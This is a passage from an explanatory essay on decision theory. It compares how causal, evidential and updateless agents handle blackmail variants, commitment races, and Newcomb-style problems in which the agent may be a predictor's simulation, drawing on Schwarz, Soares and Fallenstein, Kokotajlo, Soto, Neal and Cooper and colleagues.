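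A CDT agent that can modify itself will therefore fix only part of the problem. It will refuse blackmailers who base their predictions on its modified code, but give in to those who use a copy of an earlier version. Choosing policies instead of acts does not fix the rest, because a policy chosen now has no causal effect on that copy either. The agent also needs UDT's other main idea, that the same algorithm gives the same output wherever it runs. It then treats the copy's decision as its own and commits to refusing. Counterfactual Blackmail doesn't require this second idea, because an agent that chooses policies by their causal effects already refuses there.

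Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that nobody had a satisfactory formal account of the second idea. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains one difficulty in *On Functional Decision Theory*, his critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. If a program refuses on a given input, it is mathematically impossible for it to pay on that input, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from an impossibility. One could therefore prove both that the researcher would release the virus if the program paid and that the researcher would not. Schwarz suggests supposing instead that you are the kind of agent who pays, since what kind of agent you are could have been different.

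### Paying for good news

Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail problem adds an event that the AI can't influence. The trading AI has invested in a company whose head is the subject of rumors, and it thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal, which would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the AI would pay $100 million if it received a certain message. The researcher sends the message if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. In the message, the researcher explains this rule and asks for the money. Later writers call the problem XOR blackmail, after the logical term for exactly one of two statements being true.

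| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the message comes | Message comes, AI loses $100 million | No message, AI loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse if the message comes | No message, AI loses nothing | Message comes, AI loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

An EDT agent that receives the message pays, because under the rule, paying would mean that there is no scandal and the AI loses only $100 million, while refusing would mean that there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal. An AI that would pay suffers scandals just as often as one that would refuse, and it also pays $100 million whenever there isn't one. David Lewis accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news", and his criticism applies to this AI.

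The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an EDT agent usually won't pay for good news in this way if it knows enough about its own motives. His defense works when a hidden cause produces both the bad event and a desire to act a certain way, because an agent that notices the desire learns nothing more about the event from the act. In Evidential Blackmail, the link between the AI's motives and the scandal comes from the researcher's rule for sending the message rather than from a hidden cause, and Soares and Fallenstein say that Eells's defense does not apply.

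CDT and updateless agents both refuse to pay in Evidential Blackmail. Paying saves nothing at any stage, and refusing is better however bad the researcher is at predicting. In Counterfactual Blackmail, by contrast, paying saves $50 million once the virus is out, so refusing makes sense only as part of a policy. Evidential Blackmail is therefore more an argument against EDT than an argument for being updateless. Even an EDT agent would commit to refusing if it could do so before any message came, because committing would not be evidence of a scandal and would save $99.6 million on average.

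### Refusing a threat that has already arrived

Schwarz's main objection concerns threats where paying would help. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts people extremely reliably but not infallibly. You are certain you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter future blackmailers. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. An agent following Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, which agrees with UDT about blackmail, refuses on the grounds that people who refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz answers that you have received one, and that not being blackmailed "isn't on the table".

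A commenter objected that an updateless agent would pay if the demand were small enough. The earlier calculation implies that, for a demand d and a threatened harm h, refusing is better only when the blackmailer's accuracy exceeds h/(h + d). If ruin costs $100,000 and the demand is $1, the blackmailer has to be right more than 99.999% of the time for refusing to be better. Schwarz replied, correctly, that the blackmailer in the example can be that reliable. But no real blackmailer is nearly that accurate, and the feeling that you should just hand over the dollar may come partly from imagining an ordinary blackmailer, whom an updateless agent would also pay.

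In an example from forum discussions, the agent's life is at stake rather than a tiny payment. An emperor likes to watch his bear chase prisoners, and he lets a prisoner go if he expects no chase. You shout that you will stand still. The emperor, who reads faces with 99% accuracy, decides that you are bluffing and releases the bear. If you run, you have a 25% chance of escaping, and if you stand still, you die. The updateless agent still stands still, because that policy carries only a 1% risk of death, the chance that the emperor misjudges you, while a policy of running carries a risk of about 74%.

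Defenders of refusal reply that the threat is worth sending because the victim treats it as settled. If other people can tell which facts you will accept, they can arrange those facts to suit themselves. This is a good reason to want to be someone who refuses. Some defenders add that the person under threat may exist only in the blackmailer's prediction, though Schwarz is sure of being real and denies that any choice could change that.

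The two sides then disagree about how to measure success. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime, in a world like ours, if they followed Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. But he prefers to compare how agents do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose, and by that measure selfish CDT agents generally do better. His opponents weight each situation by how often an agent with a given policy would end up in it, so a refuser's rare disasters count for little. Schwarz says that he can't prove his test is right, and that his opponents can't prove theirs without assuming that we should be judging policies.

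Schwarz also separates the question of what an agent under threat should do from the question of what kind of agent an engineer should build. The policy argument answers the second question, but it doesn't follow that refusing is rational for the agent. Parfit took the same view of paying in the hitchhiker case. Even the answer to the engineer's question depends on the agent's environment, since someone might punish agents for following Yudkowsky and Soares's theory.

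An engineer could also change what the agent wants. Schwarz points out that CDT agents with a vengeful streak, too proud to submit even if both sides suffer, also rarely face blackmail, and that refusing is rational for them. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others for a world like ours. A commenter replied that this confuses goals with strategies and leaves no standard for comparing decision theories. The trading AI would also have to value its pride at more than $50 million, and pride that strong might make it refuse a blackmailer who threatens everyone, even though paying is the better policy in that case.

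Schwarz's distinction between the act and the kind of agent helps less in Retro Blackmail, because becoming a refuser is an act that the AI performs after the researcher has copied its code. Someone who judges acts only by their causal effects has to reject that act too. The distinction can therefore justify becoming a refuser only while the change can still affect the prediction.

### When both sides can commit

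In these examples the blackmailer responds to the target's policy and leaves refusers alone because it gains nothing by threatening them. But blackmailers can also commit to a policy. If the trading AI will pay anyone who would have threatened it regardless of its policy, a blackmailer has a reason to become such a person before the AI settles on a policy.

Kokotajlo (2019) named this kind of contest in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. It arises among agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether their options result from someone's earlier malice. Such agents want to commit as soon as possible, but committing too soon can be disastrous.

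Martín Soto argued in 2024 that being updateless doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. He used the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose to be aggressive or yield, and both lose badly if both are aggressive. A player who waits to see what the other does, and yields to aggression, gives the other a reason to be aggressive, so each would like to commit first. Even thinking carefully about the other player is risky, because it may reveal that the other has already committed to being aggressive, and a player who responds to this discovery will yield.

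Both players can lose by committing to aggression. Suppose that if only one player yields, the aggressive player gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both yield, both get 0, and if neither does, both lose 10. Aggression then has the higher expected value for anyone who is more than 90% sure that the other will yield. If both players are 95% sure, each commits to aggression expecting to gain 0.45, and each loses 10. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, gives a similar example in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of the same resource.

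Yudkowsky replied to Soto that information should not harm an updateless agent, because the agent responds to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but pointed out that the earlier self still has to decide which actions should depend on which information, using only its beliefs at the time. Two updateless agents with different starting beliefs can each follow the policy that looks best to them and still end up in conflict.

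In an earlier discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky described a way to make early commitments unprofitable. In his example, one player proposes how to split $10, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Yudkowsky considers $5 each fair. If the proposer insists on keeping $6, Yudkowsky accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then gets slightly less than $5 on average, regardless of who committed first, and would have done better to ask for $5.

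This works well against a player who thinks ahead about how others will respond. It doesn't stop someone who committed to demanding $6 without thinking ahead, and then both players lose the whole $10 about one time in six. The players may also disagree about what is fair. Wei Dai, who had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's example into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed there was a structural problem he couldn't resolve, and said he had only described properties a solution should have.

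*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence, argues that agents don't need to hurry to commit. According to the post, an agent only has to commit before it learns the other side's commitment by simulating it, or before it has used so much computing power that the other side can no longer simulate it. The post holds that neither deadline is close, so the agent has plenty of time to think. Soto's argument suggests that the first deadline may come sooner, because even a rough guess about what the other side will do is a crude simulation of it. An agent could still work out general principles of bargaining before it thinks about any particular opponent.

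## Versions in which you may be the predictor's simulation

An updating agent refuses Omega's request for $100 because being asked shows that the coin landed tails. But Omega may have had to simulate you to find out how you would answer. If the simulation were good enough, the simulated you would hear the same request and be just as sure that the coin had landed tails. You couldn't tell whether you were the simulation, so being asked would no longer show how the coin had landed.

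### A prediction that contains a copy of you

In *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used this idea to defend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. He argued that predicting this choice is as hard as predicting anything else about you, because you can make it depend on anything you like. In his example, you remember an annoying counselor from summer camp, count the letters in a few words related to the memory, and take one box because the total is odd. A predictor would have to know the memory and what would bring it to mind to foresee this. Aaronson counts anything that can predict you this well as another copy of you.

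Neal (2006) makes a similar argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. He had first written it up about twenty years earlier, in a paper that the journal *Mind* rejected. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. If functionalism is right, a detailed simulation of your thinking is conscious too, and you can't know that you are not the simulation.

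Unlike the real you, the simulated you chooses before Omega fills Box B, and that choice determines whether the million goes in. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate the result for an agent that thinks it equally likely to be real or simulated. Taking only Box B gains $1,000,000 for the real you if you are the simulation, and loses $1,000 if you are real. Its advantage over taking both is

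½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

So a CDT agent with these beliefs takes one box instead of its usual two. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post, defends the same conclusion. One reader objected that a theory in which choices affect earlier predictions is no longer CDT. The reply was that the simulation runs before the prediction and affects it in the ordinary way, so nothing works backward in time.

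### A simulated request for $100

Suppose Omega simulates you only if the coin lands heads, and tells the simulated you that it landed tails. Two instances of you might then hear the request: the real you after tails and the simulated you after heads. Since the coin is fair, being asked leaves you with even odds of being either. Paying loses $100 if you are real. If you are simulated, it makes Omega give the real you $10,000, and the simulated $100 costs nobody anything. The value of paying is

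½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

This is exactly the ex ante value, and a CDT agent now pays even though it updates on everything it sees.

The usual case for refusing assumes that an agent should update and that being asked rules out heads. In this version the agent still updates, but being asked doesn't rule out heads, because you could be a simulation in the heads branch. A CDT agent therefore makes the same choice when asked as it would have committed to beforehand. If Omega works this way, refusing is a mistake because it rests on being sure that you are the real one, not because it involves updating. Paying also doesn't require caring about a branch that didn't happen, since the simulated you pays to benefit the real you in the same branch.

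### Thirding and halfing

Omega might instead simulate you whichever way the coin lands. Three instances of you might then hear the request: one simulated after heads, one simulated after tails, and the real you after tails. This makes the odds harder to settle, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where experimenters wake a sleeper once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking. When she wakes, she has to say how likely heads is.

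"Thirding" weights each possible instance by the number you would expect to exist. That number is one half for all three instances, so each gets a probability of 1/3. "Halfing" keeps the probability of heads at 1/2, because you were going to hear the request at least once however the coin landed, and divides the other half equally between the two instances after tails.

With Omega's usual offer, a CDT agent pays whether it uses thirding or halfing, because paying is worth $3,300 by thirding and $4,975 by halfing. But if Omega asks for $100 and offers a reward of only $60, the ex ante value of paying is ½ × $60 − ½ × $100, or −$20, so an updateless agent refuses.

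| | Simulated after heads | Simulated after tails | Real after tails | Value of paying under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of paying | +$60 | $0 | −$100 | |
| Probability by thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −$13.33 |
| Probability by halfing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | +$5 |

A CDT agent that uses thirding refuses, while one that uses halfing pays and would lose an average of $2,000 over 100 such tosses. Thirding works here because it divides the ex ante value equally among the instances, which average 1.5 per toss. The result, −$20 / 1.5 = −$13.33, therefore always has the same sign as the ex ante value. Halfing accepts any reward above $50 because it gives the simulation after heads twice the weight of the real you after tails, although both are equally likely to exist.

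The reverse holds for an EDT agent. It takes its own answer as evidence of what all its instances will do, so if the coin landed tails, it counts the $100 loss whichever of the two instances it is. With halfing, it values the bad deal at −$20 and refuses. With thirding, it gives tails a probability of 2/3 and turns down even some good deals. If Omega offered $150 for $100, the ex ante value would be $25, but the agent would calculate 1/3 × $150 − 2/3 × $100, or about −$17. The simulation argument therefore leads to the updateless answer only if the agent's way of weighing its instances suits its decision theory.

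### Which policies CDT can endorse

Cooper and colleagues asked how generally a CDT agent can reach the ex ante best policy by having suitable beliefs about which instance it is. They represent a predictor by a function that takes the agent's policy, including any randomizing, and returns the predictor's behavior. Some of these functions match a definite number of simulations, as when a predictor that is right 75% of the time behaves like one that simulates you half the time and otherwise guesses at random. Other functions match no finite number of simulations, but if they are smooth, a generalized form of thirding still gives the agent a probability of being the prediction. Cooper and colleagues prove that in all these cases CDT can endorse any policy with the highest ex ante value.

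CDT endorses a policy in this sense if an agent that expects all its instances to follow it cannot do better by changing a single act. More than one policy may qualify. Schwarz's blackmailer, for example, demands $1 to keep quiet about something that would ruin you. Suppose he decides whether to threaten you by simulating your response perfectly. If you would refuse, only the simulated you ever hears the threat, so when you hear it, you know you are simulated and refuse, because paying would lead to a real threat. But if you expect to pay, you are as likely to be real as simulated. Refusing would then save $1 if you are simulated but ruin you if you are real, so you pay. CDT endorses both policies, though only refusing is best ex ante, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a CDT agent will find the better one.

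The proof also assumes that instances randomize independently and that a tiny change in policy can't change the prediction abruptly. Cooper and colleagues show that without the second assumption, there is at least one problem in which no reasonable beliefs about which instance you are would lead CDT to endorse the best policy. Reasonable beliefs here must give some probability to being any exact copy of you that might exist, and none to being in a situation that cannot arise.

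CDT can recommend taking both boxes even when you think you may be the predictor's simulation. Suppose Omega sets two switches to "fill" if you are certain to take only Box B, and sets both to "empty" if there is any chance that you will take both boxes. Box B gets the million unless both switches are set to "empty", so the best policy is to be certain of taking only Box B. But if you follow that policy and are the process setting one of the switches, changing that switch alone makes no difference, because the other is still set to "fill". If you are the real you, taking both boxes gains $1,000. CDT therefore tells you to take both, whatever probabilities you give to being each instance.

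### Simulated boxes and forbidden demands

The same reasoning applies to transparent Newcomb, where Omega fills Box B if you would leave the $1,000 behind when you see that Box B is full. To test this by simulation, Omega has to show the simulated you a full box, so the full box in front of you may not be real. At even odds, a CDT agent again expects to gain $499,500 more by taking only Box B. If the simulation is perfect, an agent that would take both boxes has an even stronger reason to reconsider, because its real Box B is always empty and it must be simulated whenever it sees a full one.

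The possibility that you are a simulation also seems to give you a reason to pay in extremely counterfactual mugging, in which Omega demands $100 only from people it expects to refuse. Even an infallible Omega could demand the money from a simulated you, see you pay, and give the real you $1,000 without making the demand. But the simulated Omega would then have demanded money from someone who pays, which the rules forbid. One forum critic concluded that this is a different problem, in which Omega asks you for the money if you would refuse or if you are in a simulation.

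The ordinary mugging has a similar difficulty. Omega is supposed never to lie, yet after heads it tells the simulated you that the coin landed tails. If we resolve this by saying that Omega's honesty covers only what it says outside the simulation, then you can't fully trust anything it tells you, including its description of the game, until you know you are outside.

### Predicting without simulating

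Commenters on Aaronson's post doubted that a predictor needs a complete copy of you, because it only has to foresee which boxes you take, and that may depend on a small part of your brain. One commenter added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could just check whether you knew and accepted it. In 2006 Neal answered this kind of objection by saying that anyone who believes in such accurate prediction without simulation should at least suggest how it might work.

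*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes how a predictor could be moderately accurate without simulating you. It could sort people into categories, such as philosophy graduate students, and predict that each person will do what most people in the category have done. This creates no copy of you, and Neal recommends taking both boxes. He argues that 99.99% accuracy would require "thought simulation", in which the predictor measures your brain and then simulates your thoughts and surroundings in detail. For that case, he recommends taking one box. Under CDT, the advantage of taking one box is then $499,500 regardless of the predictor's accuracy. Under EDT, it is $999,000 multiplied by the accuracy, because the calculation also includes the evidence that your other instance will make the same choice.

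Neal also considers a predictor that runs three simulations and follows the majority. If every instance were certain to take one box, no single simulation could change the result, so each instance would have a reason to take both boxes for the extra $1,000. Neal finds that the best policy is to take one box with a probability of about 99.983%, which is worth eight cents more than always taking one box. But CDT also endorses always taking both boxes, because a single simulation can't change that majority either, and an agent with this policy gets only $1,000.

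Neal doubts that anyone could simulate every human this closely. Quantum mechanics rules out a perfect copy of a brain, and some people's choices may depend on very small details. An AI running on an ordinary digital computer would be easy to copy exactly, though Neal treats its choice as a separate problem.

If we apply Neal's reasoning to the mugging, a CDT agent should pay an Omega that simulates it when the coin lands heads. It should refuse an Omega that relies on statistics about similar people, because being asked then shows that the coin landed tails. Parfit's driver, who reads faces, doesn't create a copy of the traveller either, so a CDT traveller who has reached the city still won't pay. The dispute over updating is unchanged in these last two cases.

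Cooper and colleagues suggest that you should perhaps identify with an accurate prediction even if it involves no simulation, because it will match whatever you do. This would extend the argument to every reliable predictor. But it is a strange thing to believe, because it is hard to see how you could be an entry in a table of statistics, even though you can reasonably wonder whether you are a simulated person.

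### Whether the simulation should care

Omega will presumably end the simulation once it has your answer, so if you are simulated, you won't get to use the money. An agent that cares only about its own future should then choose as if it were real, because its choice makes no difference to it if it is simulated. If it follows CDT, it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and refuses to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging.

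In the 2026 paper, Neal calls this lack of concern bizarre, because the simulated you thinks almost exactly as the real you does and can never rule out being the real you. Neal adds that people change from minute to minute, so someone who doesn't care about a nearly identical person may have no reason to care about their own future self. A forum critic of the simulation argument put more weight on continuity, and would not agree to be destroyed even if a perfect simulation followed. The real you is not a continuation of the simulation in the way that your future self is a continuation of you, and this seems a fair reason for a selfish agent to treat the real you and a future self differently.

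Neal's earlier paper mentions that the problem can be avoided by supposing you always meant to give the money to charity, so that both instances want the same thing. But this works only for unselfish agents, and the original mugging was meant to be a problem for selfish agents too.

### Bill's irrelevant simulation

Another forum commenter imagined that Omega predicts your choice without simulating anyone, but that your friend Bill simulates you hearing the request whenever the coin lands heads. Bill has no money and no influence on Omega. Because of him, you can't be sure that you are real when Omega asks you for $100, but it would be odd if that uncertainty were a reason to pay.

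A CDT agent who might be in Bill's simulation still has no reason to pay. Paying loses $100 if the agent is real and achieves nothing if it is simulated, so at even odds the expected value of paying is −$50. Doubting that it is real gives a CDT agent a reason to pay only if the simulation affects what Omega does.

Without Bill's simulation, an EDT agent refuses to pay because it knows that the coin landed tails. When Bill runs the simulation, there is a 50% chance that the coin landed heads, and paying is strong evidence that Omega predicted payment and will give the real agent $10,000. With a perfect predictor, the EDT agent values paying at $4,950 and so pays, although the simulation doesn't change the payoffs. An updateless agent pays whether or not Bill runs the simulation, because the ex ante value of paying is the same in both cases.
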